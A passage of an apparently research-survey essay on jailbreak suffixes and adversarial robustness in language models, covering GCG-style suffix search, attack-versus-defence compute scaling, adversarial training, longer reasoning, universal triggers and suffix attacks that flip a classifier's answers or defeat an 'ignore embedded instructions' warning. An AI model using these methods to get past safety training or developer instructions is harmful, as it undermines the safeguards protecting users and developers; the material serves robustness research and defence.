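Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with normal answers. The resulting chat models did about as well as models trained on the readable versions, winning 47% to 52% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence that models read the garbled text, because the instructions may not have mattered much. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama-3-8B scored 57.9% after training with garbled instructions, but also 56.9% with random tokens instead and 60.4% with no instructions at all. Gemma-2-9B did benefit from the garbled text, scoring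 66.8% on the same questions, compared with 55.0% with random tokens.

### Familiar pieces in unfamiliar combinations

No corpus contains most of these strings, but broad data may still cover them. Most long sentences that people write are also new to a model. Su and colleagues give the example of a question about James Bond followed by random symbols, which anyone can understand even though it has probably never appeared online. Similarly, most middle-game Go positions are new to KataGo, and it plays them extremely well. So coverage has to mean that the training data contained enough similar cases to teach the model the right response.

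Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, came close to measuring this. They worked mainly with Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. They searched for ten-token prompts that made the model produce a chosen continuation exactly, and kept 208 successes. They counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in the Pile. Most pairs inside the prompts never occur there, but the pairs formed by the last token of the prompt and the first token of the continuation are about as common as those in natural text. The model was continuing the end of the prompt much as it would continue a normal sentence.

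In 73% of the prompts, the team could delete at least one token without changing the continuation. Some tokens were fillers, which couldn't be deleted but could be replaced with many unrelated tokens. Others were keywords, which could be replaced with only a few tokens, often close in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Changing a keyword sometimes changed the continuation to fit the new word. When the team replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one nonsense prompt, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of the largest in Arizona.

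Natural prompts had similar properties. On average, the team could delete 61% of their tokens and still get the same continuation, and the last token was again the most important. The model relies heavily on the final word and a few keywords even when the text is grammatical, so it doesn't seem to have a special way of processing nonsense. The search exploits this reliance.

The strings in these results are unfamiliar as wholes but made of familiar pieces, as is the ring in Go. If David Wu's explanation of the miscounted liberties is right, KataGo was applying a learned method to a kind of position that self-play rarely produced. A suffix can likewise exploit what a model learned and still be a kind of input that training didn't prepare the model for.

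None of the three studies tested jailbreak suffixes. Their searches looked for strings that carry particular content, whereas a suffix only needs to stop the model from refusing a request already stated in plain words. The last-token effect also can't work in quite the same way for a suffix, since chat software puts fixed markers between the suffix and the answer. There are signs that suffixes carry some meaning, such as the garbled instruction to begin with "Sure" that Zou and colleagues found in one. But a suffix that only pushes against the refusal direction might have no meaning for either humans or the model.

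Rakotonirina and colleagues' replacement test could help settle this. If a suffix still worked when its tokens were replaced with others of similar meaning, but failed when the replacements were unrelated, the attack would depend on meanings the model had learned. If both kinds of replacement did equally well or badly, that explanation would look much less likely.

### What each answer does to the breadth hypothesis

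If suffixes work through learned meanings, the model is responding to a scrambled cue with a kind of text its corpus contained, not failing for lack of varied data. That doesn't refute the strongest version of the breadth hypothesis, at least if it covers only what pretraining was supposed to teach, since the model is continuing text as it learned to. But the hypothesis then gives little reassurance about safety. More varied data would give the model more behavior to suppress and perhaps more ways to cue it, so the modest version could be wrong about the direction of breadth's effect on this kind of failure.

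If suffixes instead work because the model has no sound basis for responding to them, they are much closer to rings. The broad corpus left a gap, as self-play did, and an attacker found it. This would count against the strongest version. The modest version could survive, but it couldn't rely on data to fill the gap, because no corpus can contain more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Breadth would have to help by teaching models to handle text unlike anything they have seen. Duan and colleagues' results suggest that current models do this rather well, but the same tolerance may help an attacker, because a model that ignored garbled text would also ignore a garbled suffix.

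The two answers imply different remedies. If suffixes exploit behavior learned from the corpus, developers should remove the worst text before pretraining. The notes to the Cognitive Revolution interview list such filtering among the remedies Gleave is most optimistic about for models with public weights, and OpenAI used it for its gpt-oss models. If suffixes work because they are unfamiliar input, filtering shouldn't help, and developers should train models on optimized strings instead.

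Researchers could also test this view by pretraining two models of the same size, one on a broad corpus and one on the same corpus with harmful text removed. They would give both the same safety training and compare how much computing power an attacker needs to find a suffix for each. They would have to record refusals separately from the quality of the answers, because a suffix might stop the filtered model from refusing just as easily, but the model might have nothing harmful to tell the attacker.

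## The view that breadth and scale make attacks costlier without ending them

A fourth view is that robustness should be measured by how much computing power an attacker needs to make a model fail, which several of the experiments proposed so far would compare across models. An attacker who searches long enough will make almost any model fail, but more varied data, more parameters and adversarial training can all increase the computing power needed. On this view, a model is safe in practice if nobody who wants to break it has the resources to do so.

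This view includes the modest version of the breadth hypothesis, that broad training makes blind spots rarer or harder to find, but it is also compatible with attacks taking more effort for reasons unrelated to breadth.

### Size on its own

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how vulnerability changes with size in two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They fine-tuned the models on classification tasks with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam, then used GCG to search for a suffix that made the model give the wrong answer. They counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly without a suffix. They ran a separate search for each input, so the suffixes weren't universal.

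Besides identifying spam email, the six tasks included judging whether a film review was positive, which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful, which was more harmless, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. On film reviews, larger Pythia models were much harder to attack. The attack worked on almost every review against the smallest and on fewer than 20% against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On word length, size gave no protection, even though accuracy rose from 88% to 96% as the models got larger. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat harder to attack on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

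Part of this irregularity is due to chance. In the first stage of the project, described in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI fine-tuned copies of the same Pythia models saved at slightly different points near the end of pretraining. Some copies were much easier to attack than others, and these chance differences could outweigh a doubling of model size, or sometimes a tenfold increase. Training apparently finds one of many solutions that work about equally well on ordinary text, only some of which resist attack.

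Where size does help, it also takes a large increase to gain much protection. In his 2024 talk, Gleave said that the attack success rate on spam had fallen from around 90% to 10% as the models grew about a thousandfold.

Other studies give even less evidence that size protects a model. *PromptRobust* (2023) found no clear relation between size and resistance to altered prompts, and smaller Llama-2 chat models sometimes did better than larger ones. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), larger models were more vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, though this was less true of the GPT models, which had stronger safety training. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Ren and colleagues in which models with more pretraining tended to do worse on jailbreak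 tests. Those tests mix resistance with capability, however, since a more capable model can also follow a wider range of disguised requests.

Howe and colleagues did find on one further task, in which Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests, that the larger the model, the less often a suffix undid its refusals. They attribute this to the safety training the models had already received, because larger models learn more from each example of it. So size may make attacks harder mainly by making later training more effective.

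### What more computing power buys the attacker

The results are much more regular from the attacker's side. For both families and every size, Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly with the computing power spent on the attack. They describe the relation with a straight line:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* log *C* + *b*

Here *p* is the success rate, *C* is the attacker's computing power, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the task. The odds of success are *p* / (1 − *p*), so each doubling of computing power multiplies the odds by 2 to the power *a*. The table shows this effect for an attack that starts with a 1% success rate, using two illustrative values of *a*.

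| Computing power | Success rate, *a* = 1 | Success rate, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1% | 1% |
| 2 units | 2% | 1.4% |
| 32 units | 24% | 5% |
| 1,024 units | 91% | 24% |

A defender can therefore make attacks harder in two ways, by lowering the initial success rate or by reducing *a*, so that extra effort helps the attacker less. Larger models often had both advantages. But as the graded view predicts, the formula has no value of *C* at which attacks stop working.

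Attacking a larger model takes more computation partly because every step of the search runs the model. A step on a model ten times the size takes about ten times as much computation. Larger Pythia models also took more steps to break, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. To account for model size, Howe and colleagues divided the computation used in the attack by the computation used to pretrain the model. Even by that measure, larger models were usually harder to attack.

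### Training against suffixes

Adversarial training reduced successful attacks far more than increasing model size did. Howe and colleagues attacked a model, added the altered texts to a pool with their correct labels, trained the model on a mixture of these and ordinary texts, and repeated the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. On the spam task, adversarial training with a hundred-thousandth of the computing power used for pretraining cut an attack's success rate from 50% to below 10%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in vision systems, where a loss of accuracy discourages developers from using adversarial training.

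Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but each round took so much more computing power that they used more in total. The larger model has the advantage when attacked examples are scarce, for instance because people have to write them.

Developers don't know in advance what attacks they will face, so it matters whether training against one attack protects a model from others. Models trained against GCG also resisted a weaker search method called BEAST. When the team moved the nonsense string from the very end of the text to shortly before the end, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, even though a person would see it as the same trick. The team ran this last test only once for each model because it took more compute.

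FAR.AI had suggested in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* that larger models learn something abstract from adversarial training, such as ignoring the last few tokens if they look suspicious. A rule like that would explain the new result, since it gives no protection against suspicious tokens at the start of the text. KataGo, too, kept losing to slightly different rings after training on many of them. Unlike KataGo, these models all had broad pretraining, but they still didn't learn the simple, general rule of ignoring stray nonsense wherever it appears.

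The evidence on weaker attacks is also unsettled. In FAR.AI's first results, training against random strings helped only the larger models resist GCG, but in the later, larger study it helped the smaller models more.

### When both sides double their spending

Attackers and defenders can both use more computing power, so for each model, Howe and colleagues plotted the computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the amount the defender has used for adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. The points lie roughly along a line. If its slope is *s*, the computing power the attacker needs grows in proportion to the defender's raised to the power *s*.

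A slope of 1 would mean that neither side gains when both double their computing power. In the team's experiments, the slope was below 1 at every model size. If it were 0.5, then each time the defender doubled its computing power, the attacker would need only 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much to keep a 2% success rate. An attacker who also doubled would succeed more than 2% of the time. After ten doublings, the defender would be using 1,024 times as much computing power as at the start, while the attacker would need only 32 times as much.

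In his talk, Gleave had given a more favorable estimate based on earlier results: doubling adversarial training doubles the compute an attacker needs. He added that the defender was still using orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker. The comparison is less one-sided than it sounds, because the defender trains the model once to protect it on every input, whereas the attacker's compute in these experiments is for a single input, and an attacker would have to repeat the work for each new one.

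A universal suffix takes away this advantage. Suppose a search for one input costs $10 and a search for a universal suffix costs $1,000. If the universal suffix works on 500 requests, it costs $2 per request, and once someone publishes it, everyone else can use it for free. The cost that protects a model is then the first successful attacker's cost, divided among everyone who uses the suffix. Howe and colleagues didn't measure that cost, so their slopes probably make the defender's position look better than it is wherever suffixes are universal.

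The most hopeful finding from Howe and colleagues is that on a larger model, using the same share of computing power for defense forces the attacker to use a larger share. They conjecture that if this continues as models grow, attacks will eventually take more computing power than defense, even though the slope of each model's line stays below 1.

This is a long extrapolation, since the Pythia models have at most about 12 billion parameters and the clearest example is a single task, spam. The slope is also worse for the defender when the attack differs from the ones used in training. On the other hand, the team generated its training examples with GCG, and cheaper methods exist, so a defender might get more for the same money. Gleave points out that larger models are also more valuable to exploit. The higher cost won't deter attackers if the reward for breaking a model grows as fast.

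### Separating breadth from size

All the Pythia models learned from the same collection of about 300 billion tokens, so comparing them can show the effect of size but not of breadth. The Qwen2.5 collection was about 60 times larger, at 18 trillion tokens, though Howe and colleagues estimate that most of the models saw only about 10 trillion. Size made less difference to robustness in this family, and the researchers suspect that the enormous dataset is one reason. But a larger collection isn't necessarily more varied, and much of the Qwen2.5 data came from other language models. The two families also differ in their later training.

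Image classifiers provide a cleaner comparison. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) trained some classifiers only on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They first pretrained others on small versions of images from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of CIFAR photographs classified correctly, before and after an attacker made small changes to them.

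| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial, after adversarial pretraining | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Pretraining on more images raised accuracy under attack by 11.6 and 9.2 percentage points but barely changed it otherwise. The gain didn't depend on seeing similar objects, since removing 153 related classes from the pretraining images lowered the accuracy of a smaller version of the classifier by only about one point. This is good evidence for breadth, but the images helped substantially only when the team also attacked the classifier during pretraining, using the right kind of attack. Developers don't usually attack chat models during pretraining.

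Studies of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, also separate the effect of data variety from that of data quantity. CLIP is unusually robust to natural shifts, such as a change from photographs to sketches. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested several possible reasons and found that the robustness depended on which images the model was trained on. It ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions and the training objective. But this protection doesn't seem to extend to attacks. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) cites a 2021 experiment in which CLIP was no more robust to adversarial changes than models trained on images alone.

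A participant in the 2023 online discussion of the Go attack noticed the same split in a comparison of many image classifiers. Those trained on more data did better than expected on natural shifts, but adversarial training was much more effective against adversarial changes. Even for natural shifts, the benefit of variety has limits. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) describes preliminary experiments that fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on different data sources, using wildlife-camera photographs. Changing the pretraining source made a model better or worse overall, but it didn't improve performance on unfamiliar photographs beyond what performance on familiar ones would predict.

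For language, the nearest evidence again concerns natural shifts. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, such as short reviews by film critics and then long ones by ordinary viewers. Larger versions of the language model BERT were no more robust to the change than smaller ones. RoBERTa, which resembles the large version of BERT but was trained on more text, was more robust. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because an older method trained on about 840 billion tokens was less robust than BERT, which was trained on about 3 billion. The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa also isn't fully controlled, and the team deliberately left out attacks.

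*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) suggests why breadth might help only up to a point. Suppose a model is trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and nearly all the training pairs that share most of their words have the same meaning. The model may learn to count shared words. Pretraining helps it learn from the few pairs that break the pattern, and more pretraining data helps further, but pretraining can't make up for a complete lack of such pairs. On this account, a broadly pretrained model needs fewer counterexamples but still needs some. That would also fit the results on image pretraining, in which more images helped once the classifier had seen attacks.

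Some evidence from language models supports this too. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that adding attacks to pretraining raised BERT's score by 6.4 points on a reading test with misleading sentences inserted. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) also found that adding altered examples to the pretraining data, or altering the input text during training, improved robustness more than disturbing the model's internal representation of the words. Broad pretraining without attacks doesn't guarantee an advantage even on noisy data. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found that the pretrained ones handled noise worse than older types did.

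A search found no study that varies the diversity of a language model's pretraining text while keeping its size fixed, then attacks the resulting model. The claim that breadth itself makes attacks harder therefore rests mostly on research on images and on shifts in data that no attacker chose.

### More time to think

A defender can also use more computing power when the model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and a developer can let them write more, which resembles giving KataGo more visits. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this makes models harder to attack. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, two reasoning models from 2024, and did no adversarial training for the tasks.

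In one set of experiments, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, which the attacker used to try to make it answer 42 or the correct answer plus one. When the attacker's effort was held fixed, its success rate usually fell toward zero as the model thought for longer. In the test most similar to GCG, the attacker used the model's weights to optimize lists of numbers fed in place of words, which is more freedom than any real user has. More thinking helped on nearly all the tasks, but a strong enough attack still worked.

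For harmful requests, longer thinking made the models better at resisting 35 known jailbreaks. It made little difference against an automated attacker that rewrote each request until it got useful information, which took only a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the fact that many of the rewritten requests no longer clearly broke the rules, so the model may have been right to answer them.

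They also had 40 people try to break o1-preview at five levels of thinking time, without telling them which level they faced. At each level, the testers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts, and the team then tried these prompts at the other four levels.

| Thinking time | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
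| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

This is among the most direct published measurements of how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed against a commercial model, and the number roughly doubles from the lowest level to the highest. The averages are rough because each level had only 20 successes. If every attempt at a level had the same chance of working, the uncertainty would be about two or three attempts at the lowest level and five at the highest, so the differences among the middle levels aren't meaningful, but the overall increase is probably real.

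*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open reasoning models. When the prompt told a model to ignore any instructions hidden in a document, more thinking helped. One model with 32 billion parameters ignored about 35% of the hidden instructions with 100 tokens of thinking and about 75% with 16,000. For harmful requests, thinking time made hardly any difference.

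Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can make a model less robust if the attacker can read it, because anything harmful in the reasoning counts as a leak even when the final answer is safe. Even if each token carries only a small risk of a leak, a long enough chain will almost certainly contain one. When the team counted hidden instructions that appeared in the reasoning as leaks, one model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20% as its thinking time increased. Many commercial developers hide the reasoning, but open models show it.

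Longer thinking also can't easily make up for gaps in training. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. They altered each image to make the model repeat an insult, then added a written instruction to ignore any text in the picture. The instruction made a model with extensive adversarial training much harder to attack. It made almost no difference for a model with a little of this training, and the attack still succeeded against a model with none. The researchers propose that extra computation helps more when the training data resembles the parts of the attacked input, because a model has to make sense of the input before it can apply a rule to it. They also found that longer thinking became much more useful to a reasoning model after its image-processing part was given some adversarial training.

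This helps explain why extra search did so little for KataGo. The cyclic attacker's odds of winning were about 36 to 1 at 4,096 visits per move and about 2.6 to 1 at ten million, so each tenfold increase in search cut the odds by slightly more than half. If that rate continued, reducing the attacker to one win in a hundred games would take more than a thousand years per move on the same hardware. KataGo evaluates the positions it reaches with the same network that misjudges rings, so searching more positions repeats the error until the capture is close enough for the search to find. The o1 models did much better when they had a clear written rule that they could consult again as they reasoned. A refusal usually depends on the model's own judgment of the request rather than on such a rule. If a suffix distorts that judgment, longer reasoning may start from the same mistake, as KataGo's search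 does.

### How hard current models are to break

Most of these measurements come from small models or from systems that companies have since replaced. The best current commercial models withstand attacks that anyone can copy. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, resisted all of the roughly 1,500 combinations of known jailbreaks in FAR.AI's 2026 test. In 2023, single suffixes copied from open models worked on roughly a quarter to a third of requests to GPT-4.

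The test shows that the easiest attacks no longer work on these two models, but it doesn't show how much effort a new one would take. Developers could have known about the 1,500 combinations and trained against them, so the lack of successes doesn't suggest a true success rate below about 0.2%, as it would if the combinations were a random sample of possible attacks.

We also can't infer much about breadth from the improvement, because current models have had more safety training and use more compute when answering than those of 2023. Adversarial training has the best experimental support as a way to make attacks require more effort. To find out how fast the required effort is rising, testers would need to report how much it takes to get a first success against each new model, as Zaremba and colleagues did for o1-preview.

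## Whether suffixes also cause errors where no refusal is involved

Losing a Go game is a failure of competence, whereas a chat model that drops a refusal may only have failed to comply with its developer's policy. The refusal experiments are therefore all compatible with the view that suffixes merely get past a thin layer of safety training. If that view is right, optimized strings should do much less damage to the model's performance on factual questions, arithmetic and classification, where there is nothing to refuse. If one fixed string makes a broadly pretrained model get many of these wrong, the failure is much more like losing at Go.

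Howe and colleagues' suffixes caused plain errors, such as labeling spam as ordinary email, but only in models fine-tuned for a single task and with a separate search for each input. A better parallel to the ring would be one suffix that works on many inputs, against a model not fine-tuned for a single task.

### What counts as an error

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that failures of language models are harder to define than the failures researchers used to study. In the older work on photographs, an attack succeeded only if small changes to the picture made the classifier give the wrong label. The limit on changes was essential because larger ones could change which label was right. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" has made no mistake.

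Jailbreaks have no such definition. No formal rule determines which answers are harmful, and the input has no natural limit, since the developer wants the model never to give certain answers, whatever the user types. Some successes are trivial, because an attacker who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence learns nothing new about the model if it complies.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposite view, that refusing is the simpler problem. On this view, a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier has to label guacamole correctly and also never label a cat "guacamole". They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, which makes it hard to define the outputs a chat model must avoid.

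For scientific work, they recommend narrower, clearly defined problems. Tasks with known answers, which Gleave also preferred, are an obvious choice, but the earlier condition that the added text must not change the right answer then applies again. This condition is a problem for several of the experiments on errors.

### Single words that defeated older systems

The best early evidence comes from Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They used gradients to search for short strings that would produce a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. In one task, a system decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The team put a single word in front of the second sentence. The table gives accuracy on pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. The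 search used the first two systems in the table but not the third.

| Word added | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Decomposable Attention with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| "sad" | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| "championship" | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

A drop from 90% to almost nothing is as complete as any failure in Go. Some of the drop may reflect correct answers, though, because adding "nobody" can reverse the meaning of a sentence and adding "sad" can introduce a detail that the first sentence doesn't support. The effect of "championship" is harder to explain this way. When the correct label was contradiction, the best trigger words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

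Wallace and colleagues trace the effect to the dataset. The people who wrote its contradicting sentences often used words like "nobody". A model could therefore score well by treating those words as a sign of contradiction, and the triggers exploited that shortcut.

Other tasks gave similar results. Adding three words with no obvious emotional content to positive film reviews cut a system's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In a reading test, the team added a sentence to each paragraph to make the system give an answer they had chosen in advance. With the simplest system, this worked on nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions. The system also answered 72% of "why" questions with a violent phrase unrelated to the paragraph.

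Most of these systems were not broadly pretrained. They started with a list of numbers for each word, derived from large collections of text, but learned how to combine words by training on the dataset for a single task. Some systems used ELMo, a pretrained network that represents each word in its context, but it gave little protection, as the last column of the table shows. However, ELMo was trained mostly on news text, and the part of the system that made the decision was still trained on one task. A supporter of the breadth hypothesis could therefore accept all these results as further examples of the effects of narrow training.

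The exception was GPT-2, the only model in the study with broad pretraining, which OpenAI had trained on a large and varied collection of web pages. With a trigger in front of the user's text, GPT-2 produced racist text even when the user's words had nothing to do with race. A trigger found on the version with 117 million parameters also worked on the version with 345 million. But this failure is the hardest in the study to call an error. GPT-2 had no safety training and no task except to continue text, and the trigger itself mentioned a racial group, so a hateful continuation may have been a reasonable prediction.

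### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Mathematics avoids this difficulty because each problem has a known answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would make reasoning models get problems wrong. Their main target was DeepSeek R1, a broadly pretrained model that was then extensively trained to reason step by step. R1 is slow and expensive to run, so they had another language model rewrite problems until DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same developer, gave a wrong answer.

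They began with 1,618 problems that V3 could solve and found rewrites of 574 that made it fail. R1's answers to 114 of the rewritten problems also appeared wrong. When the team checked these 114 by hand, only about 60% of the problems still meant the same as the original, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 genuine errors, about half of the 114.

From these they chose three sentences that didn't depend on the problem: a piece of financial advice, a remark about how much cats sleep, and a question asking whether the answer might be near a certain number. They added each one to 225 new problems. The table shows how many times more often the models made mistakes with each sentence, assuming that the published results list the sentences in the same order as the descriptions. The second model is smaller and was trained on R1's answers.

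| Sentence added | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | × 1.7 | × 1.94 |
| Remark about cats | × 1.0 | × 1.24 |
| Question suggesting a number | × 2.0 | × 1.24 |
| Any of the three causes a mistake | × 3.0 | × 2.83 |

The claim that the sentences triple the error rate comes from the last row, where R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% and the smaller model's reached 8%. But that row counts a mistake in any of three attempts, a problem that also affected the early jailbreak results for PaLM-2. If R1 makes a mistake on 1.5% of single attempts with nothing added, the chance of at least one mistake in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%. The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 8.2%. These are almost exactly the rates that Rajeev and colleagues attribute to the attack.

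Mistakes tend to fall on the same hard problems, so three plain attempts would probably produce somewhat fewer mistakes than this. Even so, the combined figure is very weak evidence that the sentences had any effect. The separate rows are better evidence, and they suggest that a single sentence can roughly double R1's error rate, from about 1.5% to 3%, or about three or four extra problems out of 225.

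The remark about cats gave the study its title, and according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. But in the table, it has no effect on R1 and a small effect on the other model. The sentence suggesting a number affected R1 most, and it is also the least irrelevant. A question like that might well influence a student, particularly if it seemed to come from the teacher.

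The sentences also made some answers longer, which costs money but isn't an error. With them, R1 wrote more than twice as much in 16.2% of cases, and OpenAI's o1 did so in 9.9%. The sentences probably caused only part of this, because the length of a model's reasoning varies between attempts anyway.

These results show that irrelevant text can make a broadly pretrained model slightly less reliable, but they provide little evidence that one string can make it fail badly. A system that solves about 97% of the problems with the sentence attached doesn't have a blind spot in the sense used for Go.

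### One suffix for many documents

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) presents a stronger case, an attack on Jev, a commercial model that makes decisions instead of writing text. A developer gives Jev a question and a document, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer. The same model can handle many tasks because the question defines the task.

The team used nine collections of documents, including news reports, patents, court decisions and scientific papers. They chose one yes-or-no question to ask about every document in a collection, such as whether a patent was about chemistry or metallurgy. They kept only documents for which the right answer was yes and Jev gave that answer a probability of at least 80%. For each collection, they searched for one suffix using ten documents and tested it on 30 others (24 in one case). They had no access to Jev's weights, so the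 search relied on the probabilities Jev returned.

The suffixes changed Jev's answer from yes to no on 114 of the 264 held-out documents, or 43% (95% confidence interval 37% to 49%). Jev made no errors on these documents without a suffix, and adding a neutral note of similar form had no effect. The rate ranged from 10% in the collection of news reports to 67% in the collection of patents.

Liu and colleagues took care that the added text couldn't change the right answer. They banned words related to each question's subject, and they left film reviews out of the totals because extra words can change whether a review is favorable. A patent about chemistry is still about chemistry with a line of garbled text at the end, so a model that misclassifies it because of that text is making a clear error that few people would make.

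The effect also doesn't seem to come from quirks of one dataset, unlike the effect of "nobody". The suffix found on full scientific papers, with a question about computer science, changed 90% to 100% of the answers in five other collections, four of which had questions about other subjects. That suffix did best of the nine, and the average over all 72 pairings of a suffix with another collection was 18%.

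### Whether Jev was following an instruction

Jev may have treated the suffix as an instruction and followed it. That would be a security problem for the developer, but a less interesting one, since following directions in a document requires understanding them. Liu and colleagues compared this explanation with the possibility that Jev was responding to a particular pattern of words, whatever they meant.

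Most of the evidence suggests that the suffixes worked as a pattern of words rather than as an instruction. Directly asking for the wrong answer, in any of five common forms, changed none of the answers. The suffixes made no such requests, but several contained a garbled question about the answer itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that Jev took this question-like text as evidence about the real question. When the team repeated the original test, the suffixes changed 46% of the answers. Shuffling the words reduced this to zero, and deleting or replacing a single key word reduced it to 4% or less. A sensible instruction would usually still work after small changes like these.

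The team also added a warning to the developer's question, telling Jev to ignore any instructions inside the document. The table gives the number of changed answers, with the collections grouped by the form of their suffix.

| Collections | Documents | Changed without the warning | Changed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five whose suffixes kept the complete question-like pattern | 150 | 80 | 148 |
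| The other four | 114 | 42 | 7 |

In the first group, the warning made matters much worse, and Liu and colleagues found that it happened to contain some of the words the pattern depends on. In the second group, the warning worked, as expected if those suffixes acted partly as instructions. The pattern explanation is therefore well supported for five of the nine suffixes and less certain for the rest.

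The failure is shallower than KataGo's in that Jev could evidently still identify what the documents were about. Each time, the team asked Jev the same thing in two formats, as a statement to judge true or false and as a choice between yes and no. The five suffixes with the complete pattern changed many of the true-or-false answers but none of the 150 yes-or-no answers, so they must have disturbed how Jev reached one kind of answer. This resembles the account of jailbreaks in which the model still represents a request as harmful, but that representation no longer leads to a refusal. The yes-or-no format is also vulnerable, as a separate search found suffixes that changed 22 of 60 such answers in two collections.

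### How broadly Jev was trained

The weakest point in this evidence about the breadth hypothesis is the uncertainty over how Jev was trained. Liu and colleagues do not report what text it learned from. They describe it as a kind of language model, and it can answer questions about patents and court decisions without separate training for each, which would be hard to explain without broad pretraining. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe announced the model in September 2026 and calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. This decision training came after pretraining and could be narrow, so someone who blames refusal failures on later training could blame it for Jev's errors too.

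This reply is weaker than it was for the older systems. A classifier trained only on one set of sentence pairs had no chance to learn that "championship" is irrelevant, whereas Jev handles questions on subjects as different as sports, chemistry and human rights law. Nearly every useful model gets some further training after pretraining. If training for decisions can undo what a model learned in broad pretraining about recognizing a chemistry patent, breadth protects less than its supporters hope.

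Other evidence that doesn't depend on Jev supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues cite work by Soor and colleagues, who found universal suffixes that lower the accuracy of open language models on several classification tasks the models had not been specially trained for. The cleanest experiment would attack a model that had only been pretrained, using facts or simple classifications that it reliably gets right when given a few examples. If a single suffix made its answers wrong, later training could not be the cause.

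### A suffix that changes the language of the answer

Some suffixes have large effects without causing any clear error. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, Akar (2026) looked for strings that make small chat models answer English prompts in German. Akar first found a direction in the models' activations by comparing German text with English, much as Arditi and colleagues had compared harmful requests with harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model write German. Akar then searched for a suffix that would change the activations in the same way.

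He optimized one suffix for each model on 20 prompts and tested it on 30 others. The suffixes produced German answers to 73.3% of the test prompts with Gemma-2-2B, 80.0% with Qwen3-1.7B and 96.7% with Llama-3.2-3B. With only 30 test prompts, the differences between the models are uncertain, but the effect is clearly large.

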